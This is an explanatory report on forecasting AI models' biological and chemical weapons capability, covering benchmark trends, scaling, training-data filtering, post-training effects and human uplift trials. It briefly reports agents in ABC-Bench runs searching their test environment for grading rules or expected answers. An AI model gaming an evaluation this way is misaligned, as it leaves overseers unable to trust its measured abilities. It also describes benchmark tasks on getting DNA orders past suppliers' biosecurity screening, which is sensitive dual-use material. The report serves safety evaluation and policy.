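All of these tests measure how well models answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether AI agents can carry out biological work on a computer. The three tasks are designing pieces of DNA that fit together, getting an order past DNA suppliers' safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Agents can write and run code, and they get partial credit. All eight models beat the median biologist on every task they did not refuse. The biologists, 9 to 13 per task, averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks.

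That comparison favours the models. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every task required programming, which is where the biologists most consistently fell behind. A biologist would normally design DNA with specialised software or by hand.

The models' scores also depended on how much had been published about the task. Two models got perfect scores for programming the robot, which has public documentation. On the screening task, which has no published method, the four models that usually attempted it scored between 0.39 and 0.78. If this pattern holds, models will become good at reproducing known procedures well before they become good at devising new ones. A forecaster who extended the trend on documented tasks would then predict that a model will reach CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, earlier than it will.

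### Virology scores since 2024

The VCT provides the most useful series of scores for a forecaster, because it tests practical skill and the best models still get nearly half the questions wrong. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, already matched the median virologist answering questions in a narrow specialty. TakeOverBench's public tracker, *Biological weapons development*, lists later scores by release date, and SecureBio's two reports extend the series into 2026.

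| Date | Model | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 35% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 28% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 44% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, before release | 52% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% |

The best score rose unevenly, by 19 points in just under 19 months. Almost half the rise came between o1 and o3, two reasoning models released less than five months apart. No model in the tracker beat o3 for the next seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 then added four points, GPT-5.5 another four and GPT-5.6 Sol about two. The later rise was probably smoother than it looks in the table, because SecureBio says Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every expert before GPT-5.5 did, but does not give Gemini's score.

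A forecast made at the wrong time would have been badly off. In April 2025, a straight line through the scores of o1 and o3 would have predicted about 74% for late June 2026, and an S-shaped curve would have predicted 73%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54%. In September 2025, after five months without a new record, a forecaster might have concluded that progress had stopped.

Pre-training loss alone would also have been a poor guide to virology skill. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o1 but scored seven points lower on the VCT, so a forecast based on loss would have put the two models in the wrong order, just as with the general capability scores that Kaplan compared.

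The strict scoring rule makes the rise look steeper than the underlying improvement, as with multi-step procedures. If every question had six statements and a model judged each one independently, a score of 35% would mean it got 84% of the statements right, and a score of 54% would mean it got 90% right.

The recent gains are also small compared with the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, but that margin covers only variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all the virology problems the test could have included, the standard error is about 2.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point gain over GPT-5.5 on these questions is therefore weak evidence that it is better at virology in general.

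A single release can also improve scores by quite different amounts on different tests. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on WCB. Compared with the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, it gained about four points on the MBCT and only two on the VCT. Correctly predicting the general improvement would not have been enough to predict the gain in virology.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show the same irregularity. In November 2026 Reflection AI published the scores of 13 such models on the 107 questions in a revised VCT that need no images. Experts score 21.1% on these questions. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, while its successor, GLM-5.3, scored less than 52%. Kimi K3 came first on both the MBCT and WCB but scored 50.5% on the VCT, the same as the older Kimi K2.6. A newer version is therefore not always better at virology, even when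 it is better at biology overall. Each question counts for almost one percentage point, so part of the difference between the two GLM models may be chance.

### Larger models in the same family

The rise in scores over time reflects both larger models and better data and methods. Comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe mostly separates these effects. It also gives the forecaster the same kind of evidence as a developer who has small models and is considering a larger one.

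Knowledge scores rise steadily with model size. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama 3 models on the biology part of WMDP. The score rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. They counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model could not lower its score by refusing. The five models come from slightly different versions of Llama 3, which adds a little noise to the comparison.

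Shanghai AI Lab ran four tests on Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and on Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. The results allow a simple check of how well smaller models' scores forecast a larger model's. Each forecast in the table uses only the two smaller models in a family and assumes that the log-odds of the score rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. If the models in each family were trained on about the same amount of text, training the largest Llama took nearly six times as much compute as training the middle one, which is close to the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy. For Qwen the factor is 2.25.

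| Test and family | Small | Middle | Forecast for large | Actual score of large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, Llama | 71.6% | 83.2% | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| WMDP biology, Qwen | 73.5% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| WMDP chemistry, Llama | 53.2% | 65.7% | 74.5% | 69.4% |
| WMDP chemistry, Qwen | 53.7% | 59.8% | 62.9% | 64.5% |
| ProtocolQA, Llama | 46.3% | 40.7% | 36.3% | 45.4% |
| ProtocolQA, Qwen | 19.4% | 36.1% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
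| BioLP-Bench, Llama | 2.3% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| BioLP-Bench, Qwen | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 18.2% |

The forecasts of the large model's scores were off by an average of 3.4 points on the knowledge tests and 8.5 points on the two tests of laboratory procedures. Assuming that the large model would score the same as the middle one would have produced smaller errors, of 2.7 and 6.8 points. Two smaller models are too few to fit a curve for a single test, and a developer would want a longer series with many runs at each size.

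The BioLP-Bench results are the most worrying for anyone hoping for a warning from small models. In both families the score hardly changed between the small and middle models, then rose by 8 to 10 points. With 800 test cases, chance would normally move a score in this range by only a point or so, so the rise is real. One would expect this pattern from a test that gives a model no credit until it finds the exact error. Both forecasts were less than half the actual score, and underestimating a model is the dangerous way for a forecast to be wrong.

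On ProtocolQA, the three Llama models answered 50, 44 and 49 of the 108 questions correctly, so a fiftyfold increase in the number of weights made no visible difference. On four other parts of LAB-Bench, Llama's scores fell steadily as the models got larger, in one case from 33% to 12%. Three of those parts are meant for models that can search papers or databases, but Shanghai AI Lab tested the models without such tools. Larger models may be more likely to decline to choose an answer when they lack the information, which would lower their scores even if they were no less capable.

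Krishna and colleagues found a similar contrast in two Amazon models, whose scores differed much more on tests of procedures than on tests of knowledge. On the knowledge tests, Nova Premier scored only two points higher than the less capable Nova Pro in WMDP biology and three points higher in WMDP chemistry. On the procedural tests, it scored 14 points higher on ProtocolQA (48% against 34%) and 13 points higher on BioLP-Bench (23% against 10%).

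Training in reasoning made more difference than size on the procedure tests. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same number of weights, but R1, the reasoning model, scored 76.9% on ProtocolQA and V3 scored 48.1%. Their scores on WMDP biology were within two points of each other. A Qwen 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 52.8% on ProtocolQA when it reasoned before answering, well above the 72-billion-weight model from the previous generation, Qwen 2.5. A forecast based on size within the Qwen 2.5 family would not have predicted this.

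### Chemistry

Chemistry has no established counterpart to the VCT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical risk evaluations have received less attention than biological ones. In a typical example, Reflection AI's report describes seven automated tests for biology and a small trial with people, but WMDP is the only chemistry test it describes in detail.

WMDP's chemistry scores are also less precise than its biology scores, because the chemistry part has a third as many questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on Meta's programming model CWM, gives 95% intervals of about ±2 points for biology and ±4 to 5 points for chemistry. CWM scored 64.6% in chemistry, and the best of the three comparison models, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 76.5%. Two chemistry scores, if treated as independent, must differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely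 explanation.

Within a model family, chemistry scores rise with size much as biology scores do, and they have more room to rise. The trend over time is less clear. The best chemistry score in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, from mid-2025, was 79.4%, with no limit on how much reasoning models could write. In Reflection AI's tests of open-weight models, published in November 2026, the best was 78.2%, from GLM-5.3. Reflection AI chose each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so the models could not reason first. Because the methods differed, the two scores don't show whether models have stopped improving at chemistry.

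On WMDP, a model's biology score predicts its chemistry score fairly well. The correlation is 0.86 across the 21 pairs of scores in Shanghai AI Lab's tables (the lab tested some models both with and without reasoning). A linear fit predicts the chemistry score with a typical error of about 4 points.

Biology and chemistry scores are less closely related among strong models, whose biology scores are all close together. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83.0% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.2% and 79.4%. A developer about to train another strong model could therefore learn little about its chemistry score from a forecast of its biology score.

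Other chemistry tests suggest that the link with general capability may be even weaker. On a test of predicting whether molecules are toxic, o4-mini scored 54.5%, although it had the highest scores on WMDP biology and BioLP-Bench. Llama 3.3, a much weaker model overall, had the best score, 62.9%. On 675 ChemBench questions about toxicity and chemical safety, the best score was only 47.7%, so scores could still rise as models improve. But those questions test knowledge of hazards, and forecasters can't use them to predict whether a model will help someone whose laboratory procedure has failed.

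### Why a trend line can mislead

A test stops being useful for forecasting when most models score close to its ceiling. On WMDP biology, even the Qwen model with 7 billion weights beat the expert score by 13 points, and the strongest models all scored between 83% and 88%. The test's ceiling is probably below 100%, since large question sets usually contain some questions that are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Someone could correctly forecast that the next model will score 88% and learn almost nothing about it. Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, said in December 2025 that many of them were "pretty much saturated".

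Harder tests solve this problem, but a new test has no scores for older models. Testers can add them by running those models on the new test, if the models are still available. SecureBio's dashboard suits this purpose much better than scores collected from different companies because it uses uniform settings.

WMDP's questions are public, so they can leak into training data, and a model trained on a question and its answer can answer it correctly from memory. Copies of the questions have had more time to spread into the training data of newer models, so leaks would make the trend steeper than the real improvement. When the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested Nova Premier for Amazon, it left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP.

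An agent can also get a high score without having the skill being tested, if it finds the answers during the test. In Reflection AI's runs of ABC-Bench, some models searched the test environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, but they found nothing useful.

Refusals lower scores and can hide an ability completely. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biological work, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all of its long tasks and nearly all of its biosecurity tasks. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, which set a record on the same kind of screening task that the launch version refused.

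Testers without access to such a version often leave out the refused questions and report accuracy on the rest. This correction is only safe if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score without refusals could lie anywhere between

a × (1 − r) and a × (1 − r) + r

For a model that refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the others right, the range is 42% to 77%. If it refuses 90%, the range is 7% to 97%, so the test provides practically no information. These are roughly the refusal rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 on the HPCT.

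Claude Sonnet's scores on ABC-Bench show how refusals can distort a trend, even when the refused attempts are excluded. Sonnet 4 refused nothing and scored 0.96 for designing DNA. The later Sonnet 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts and scored 0.70 on the rest. Over the same period, the score for programming the robot, which neither model refused, rose from 0.51 to 1.00. The 0.70 is therefore much more likely to be misleading than to reflect a real decline in the newer model's ability to design DNA.

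Deciding what counts as a refusal is difficult. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then gave an answer that was partly correct. If testers drop these answers, they discard evidence of the ability they want to measure.

Small changes in how a test is run can shift scores by as much as a year's progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.2% on ProtocolQA when it reasoned before answering and 63.0% when it did not, with the same weights. Reflection AI tested its model Beam three times on each problem in the screening task. The average score was 27.9%, but the average of the best attempt at each problem was 51.6%. The higher figure is closer to what a user willing to try several times could get, if they can tell which attempt is best.

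Two reports may also use the same name for different tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers report different variants of the VCT. ABC-Bench now has at least two scoring rules for DNA design. Liu and colleagues give partial credit for a partly correct design, while Reflection AI requires a design to pass all four checks.

An organisation's figures for the same model sometimes differ. In April 2026 SecureBio gave the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2% on WCB, but its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The later figure may come from a different version of the model or a different set-up. The next release improved the score by 15 points if a forecaster uses the first figure, or by 9 if they use the second.

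## How training data, post-training and tools change the forecast

Two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in what they know about dangerous biology, because a developer can remove biological text before training. Post-training, longer reasoning and better tools can then raise a model's scores without changing its pre-training loss. A forecast based on compute therefore holds only for a stated combination of training data, post-training, reasoning length and tools, and the forecaster needs to know roughly how much each one matters.

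### Removing biology from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so a forecast based on compute would have given them all the same score.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers related to biological threats. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final part, which used more scientific text. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents in the final part to a second program, which put about half of them back. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

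| Test (guessing scores about 25% on the first three) | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The strong filter lowered the full WMDP score by 12.9 points, slightly more than the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The real loss of knowledge was probably larger, because three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the choices alone, and a filtered model can use the same shortcuts. The strongly filtered model did no better than chance when it had to judge each answer separately. Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge, even though more than half of the documents that the term list flagged in one test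 were harmless.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of papers on the removed topics. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this training, which took about 17 hours on two chips, isn't much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good text, since the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to prepare.

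Supplying documents was far more effective. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions the researchers wrote from abstracts of biology papers when each question came with the relevant abstract. A further safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, which limits the uplift. This limit applies less to a novice, who may need help understanding the passage. A forecast for a filtered model therefore has to state whether the model can search for documents.

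Filtering looked much easier to undo in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, from the training data of models with up to 1 billion weights. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the largest filtered model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The results probably differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* mostly because *DETER* measured loss on medical papers, while *Deep Ignorance* measured accuracy on WMDP questions. A model can quickly lower its loss by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer the questions.

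Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge during pre-training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's.

### Why the effect of a filter is hard to extrapolate

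The effect of a filter depends on the size of the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also used medicine as a stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. They expressed the result as a slowdown, s:

effective compute on the filtered topic = C / s

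At the largest size, s was about 30 for filtering whole documents and 7,000 for filtering words and phrases. The model filtered by words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. It scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about the same in other subjects.

The slowdown from filtering grew with model size, so a forecast for a large model would deduct too little if it used the slowdown measured on small ones. A developer that plans to filter its data should train a series of small models on the filtered text and fit a separate curve for biology. Nobody knows whether the trend continues at frontier scale, where models also learn from text written by other models, which may have been trained on unfiltered data.

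The share of text a filter removes is also a poor guide to its effect. *Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on text that included biological-threat papers, then estimated how much each token had helped it answer biosecurity questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, while filtering the same amount of text at random raised it by 0.003.

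Wider filters remove more general ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removes only Wikipedia's biology articles with one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. The narrow filter leaves relevant knowledge in neighbouring fields, while the wide one removes much that ordinary users want. The paper's alternative is to confine the topic to certain weights during training and erase those weights afterwards. A single run could then produce one model with the knowledge and one without it, and someone who stole the weights before the erasure would have the model with the knowledge. None of these experiments tested knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, so forecasters have no measured effect to use for those weapons.

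Outsiders often can't tell what a developer has removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had filtered, how much, or how well it had worked. Some filters don't target weapons information. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from the training text for Beam, and left detection tailored to individual harms for later. If a government knows only that a planned model would use "safety-filtered data", it should not lower its forecast.

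### Moonshot's filtering of cyberattack material

The published before-and-after comparison involving the largest model concerns cybersecurity. In 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI found hacking material in both the text for a late stage of pre-training and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed the material from both but kept general programming. The resulting model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

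Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor at hacking despite the filtering, according to The Indian Express, so the model's other improvements outweighed the filter's effect. A forecaster who expected the filtered model to be weaker would have been wrong.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology because it builds on programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. Laboratory troubleshooting requires such facts but also general reasoning that no biology filter would remove. The strategic judgement that matters for CB-2 may be even harder to filter out.

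A model can be much weaker at a dangerous task than its general benchmark scores would predict. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But in a simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the gap to a US official's accusation that Moonshot did this with Fable. A forecast based on K3's general scores would have overestimated its hacking ability, and a distilled model could have a similar gap in biology.

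### What reinforcement learning adds

Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, but it doesn't determine how the model tackles a long task or how much computation it spends on an answer (Microsoft AI, 2026, report on the model MAI-Thinking-1). The model learns both through reinforcement learning. By practising on tasks for which it writes out its reasoning, it gets better at splitting up a problem, checking its work and trying another approach. It can also learn when to call a tool. When the model reasons for longer, it uses more computation on each question with the same weights.

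Pre-training loss can't capture any of this, as Kaplan objected. OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, Mowshowitz attributes almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. He thinks loss misses "at least half the picture".

For virology, a forecast based on pre-training loss would have had a large error. The losses of o1 and o3 differ by only 0.002, but o3 scored nine points higher on the VCT. Even if a 0.01 fall in loss raised the score by five points, as in the invented example at the beginning, the difference in loss would explain only one of those nine points.

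Total compute is no better a guide, because it doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from pre-training. A curve fitted to 2023 models would have underestimated the reasoning models of 2025. A forecaster who then refitted the curve to include those models would treat gains that came partly from the new method as the result of compute alone, and might overestimate the capability of a run that only enlarged pre-training.

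A developer can improve the forecast by applying its latest post-training recipe to several smaller pre-trained models and measuring how much each one gains on biology tests. If the gain rises with model size, the developer can extrapolate that trend too. This covers only existing methods, and new ones may appear during the main run, which may take months.

The forecast should also account for the tasks the model will be trained on. Software can check a mathematical answer or a computer program in seconds, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks. The gains in biology so far have therefore probably come largely from better general reasoning. A developer that added thousands of biology tasks with reliable automatic scoring would be training its model differently from the earlier models on which the forecast was based, and should expect a larger gain.

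### Gains measured on biology tests

A few comparisons show how much one change to the recipe can affect a model's score. Because the models started from different scores, the last column gives each change in log-odds, the scale used earlier for S-shaped curves.

| Change | Test | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter on training data | WMDP biology | 52.8% | 39.9% | −0.52 |
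| Training in reasoning (DeepSeek-V3 to R1) | ProtocolQA | 48.1% | 76.9% | +1.28 |
| Reasoning before answering (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | ProtocolQA | 63.0% | 73.2% | +0.47 |
| More computation per answer (GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2 Pro) | WCB | 56.2% | 63.2% | +0.29 |

The last comparison, from SecureBio, is the least certain. The Pro version's score has a margin of 3.8 points, and both figures exclude the roughly 16% of questions that the models refused. The effect also depends heavily on the test. Training in reasoning helped DeepSeek's model much more on ProtocolQA than on WMDP, presumably because reasoning helps more with finding a mistake in a procedure than with recalling a fact. A forecaster can't apply a gain measured on one test to another without evidence that the gains would be similar.

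Much less is known about the effect of tools. SecureBio gives every model programming tools in its agent tests, so the results show what a model can do with them but not how much they add. Running the same tasks with and without each tool would measure this. Until someone does, the supplied abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* are a rough substitute for testing a search tool, which would provide similar passages.

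Some of the relevant tools are AI models. SecureBio's ABLE test has nine tasks for testing whether an agent can use specialised protein-design models. If another company releases a better design model, an agent that can operate it becomes more capable without any change to the agent's weights.

### Allowing for improvements after release

A model's abilities can keep improving long after pre-training ends. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and later turned it into a reasoning agent, K2 Thinking, as t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports. The agent could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. K2's weights were already public, so another group with enough money and skill could have attempted the same. Testing K2 in July would have revealed little about what models built from its weights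 could do by the end of the year.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends leaving "buffer room" for better techniques or treating test results as valid only for a limited time. It warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Someone could also combine two models, using one for ideas and the other for practical details, to get past an obstacle that would have stopped either model alone.

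A forecaster can estimate the margin from older models:

1. Record each model's biology score at release, using the best methods available then.
2. Test the same weights again after 6, 12 and 24 months with newer prompts, tools and fine-tuning.
3. Convert each gain to log-odds and add a high value from the results, such as the 90th percentile, to the forecast for the new model.

Using a high value instead of the average guards against underestimating the model. The retests must use the same questions, and the testers must check that the answers haven't leaked onto the web, where a newer search tool could find them.

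Software engineering gives a rough idea of how much elicitation could raise a score. The best public set-up raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-Bench Verified from about 33% to 62%, a difference of 1.20 in log-odds. The same difference would raise a biology score from 50% to 77%. Elicitation may matter less in biology, where a program can't run an experiment and correct itself within seconds, so this figure is only a placeholder. The Frontier Model Forum advises treating projections of later improvement as "indicative only".

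The necessary margin also depends on who controls the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can retest the model whenever it adds a tool, and can withdraw the tool. Once the weights are public or stolen, other people decide how to improve the model. The margin then has to cover any improvements they make until a stronger model is freely available, after which the old weights add little to the danger.

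### The form of a usable forecast

Companies could give governments much of the necessary information before training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that they share the expected compute, a description of the pre-training data, the expected level of capability and a plan for monitoring the run. Outsiders could then check whether the figures are consistent. To forecast weapons capability, they would also need a description of the company's plans for post-training and tools.

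With that information, the forecaster can write

log-odds of the score = B + D + P + T(t)

B is the forecast for a reference recipe, based on compute. D is the effect of changing the training data, P is the effect of changing post-training, and T(t) is the allowance for tools and better elicitation t months after release.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical run where B is zero, which corresponds to a score of 50%. It uses the measured effects of the strong filter, reasoning before answering, and the best software set-up. The ranges assume a standard error of 0.44 in log-odds, about the same as in the earlier illustrative forecast.

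| Data | Post-training | Tools and time | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Reference recipe | No tools, at release | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Strong filter | Reference recipe | No tools, at release | 37% | 20% to 58% |
| Unfiltered | Longer reasoning | No tools, at release | 62% | 40% to 79% |
| Unfiltered | Longer reasoning | Best tools, a year later | 84% | 69% to 93% |

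These ranges are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the recipe's effects. Adding the effects together may also count some gains twice, since longer reasoning and better tools can solve the same problems. For a filtered model that can search for documents, a cautious forecaster would also use the last row, because the documents might restore everything the filter removed.

Suppose the developer had chosen a score of 75% as its warning level. The same run would have less than a 1% chance of reaching that level under the conditions in the first row, and about a 90% chance under those in the last. The developer therefore has to state the conditions along with the forecast, and make a new forecast if the recipe changes. If it plans to publish the weights, it should base its decision on the last row.

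## What test scores say about real-world uplift

A developer that correctly predicts its next model will score 70% on the VCT knows how well the model will answer questions about virology experiments, but not how much it would help someone carry them out. The most direct way to measure that help is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

Nearly all uplift trials have taken place on paper or on a computer, and several showed large benefits. In the one large trial in a physical laboratory, people with access to models did no better on the main measure than people without it.

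### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

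The tasks imitated the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The two supporting tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

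The model group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned them to groups.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard method for small counts gives an interval from about −10 to +7. An uplift of 15 or 20 points is therefore very unlikely for these people, tasks and models, but the models could still have doubled a low success rate.

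The trial had little chance of detecting such an effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the internet group did slightly better on the fifth, molecular cloning. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that met that standard. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. However, comparing the groups on several tasks raises the odds that at least one difference would look significant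 by chance.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that access helps at all. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. The models seem to have helped people get further through the tasks without increasing the number who finished.

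### Trials on paper and on screen

The benefit was much larger when novices only had to answer questions or write computer programs. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

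That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The reported accuracies were about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so people with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate.

On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts average about 22%. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without, so the VCT result depends on a small group. About 90% of the participants who used models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the public safeguards, which were still in place.

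The models did not help on a long virology design task, where people scored 53% with them and 58% with only the internet. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, so the internet group did not have to find it. The right document may replace much of what a model would otherwise provide, as it did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Anthropic has run trials that ask people to write plans instead of answering questions. In its 2025 trial on acquiring a biological weapon, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026 the company reported a trial in which 33 biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model earned 64% of the available points on average, compared with 37% for those without. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors considered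 none of the plans fully workable.

The table compares these results. It assumes an internet-only score of 25% in the 2025 trial, the baseline Anthropic used for its thresholds.

| Trial | Participants and task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices, three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
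| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices, written plan | 25% | about 63% | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists, written plan | 37% | 64% | 1.7 |

The ratios depend partly on the starting rate. Even if everyone with a model had succeeded at cell culture, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Log-odds don't have this limit, and models raised them by 0.58 in cell culture and 1.96 on the VCT. Different starting rates therefore don't fully explain the gap between the laboratory and the written test.

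The newest trial, which Reflection AI published in November 2026, shows that a high VCT score does not guarantee useful help, even with planning alone. Twenty people without science degrees had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection AI's Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Beam scored 52.0% on the VCT questions without images and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, both more than twice the expert score, yet 17 of the 20 plans received no points. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user earned 85% of that group's points.

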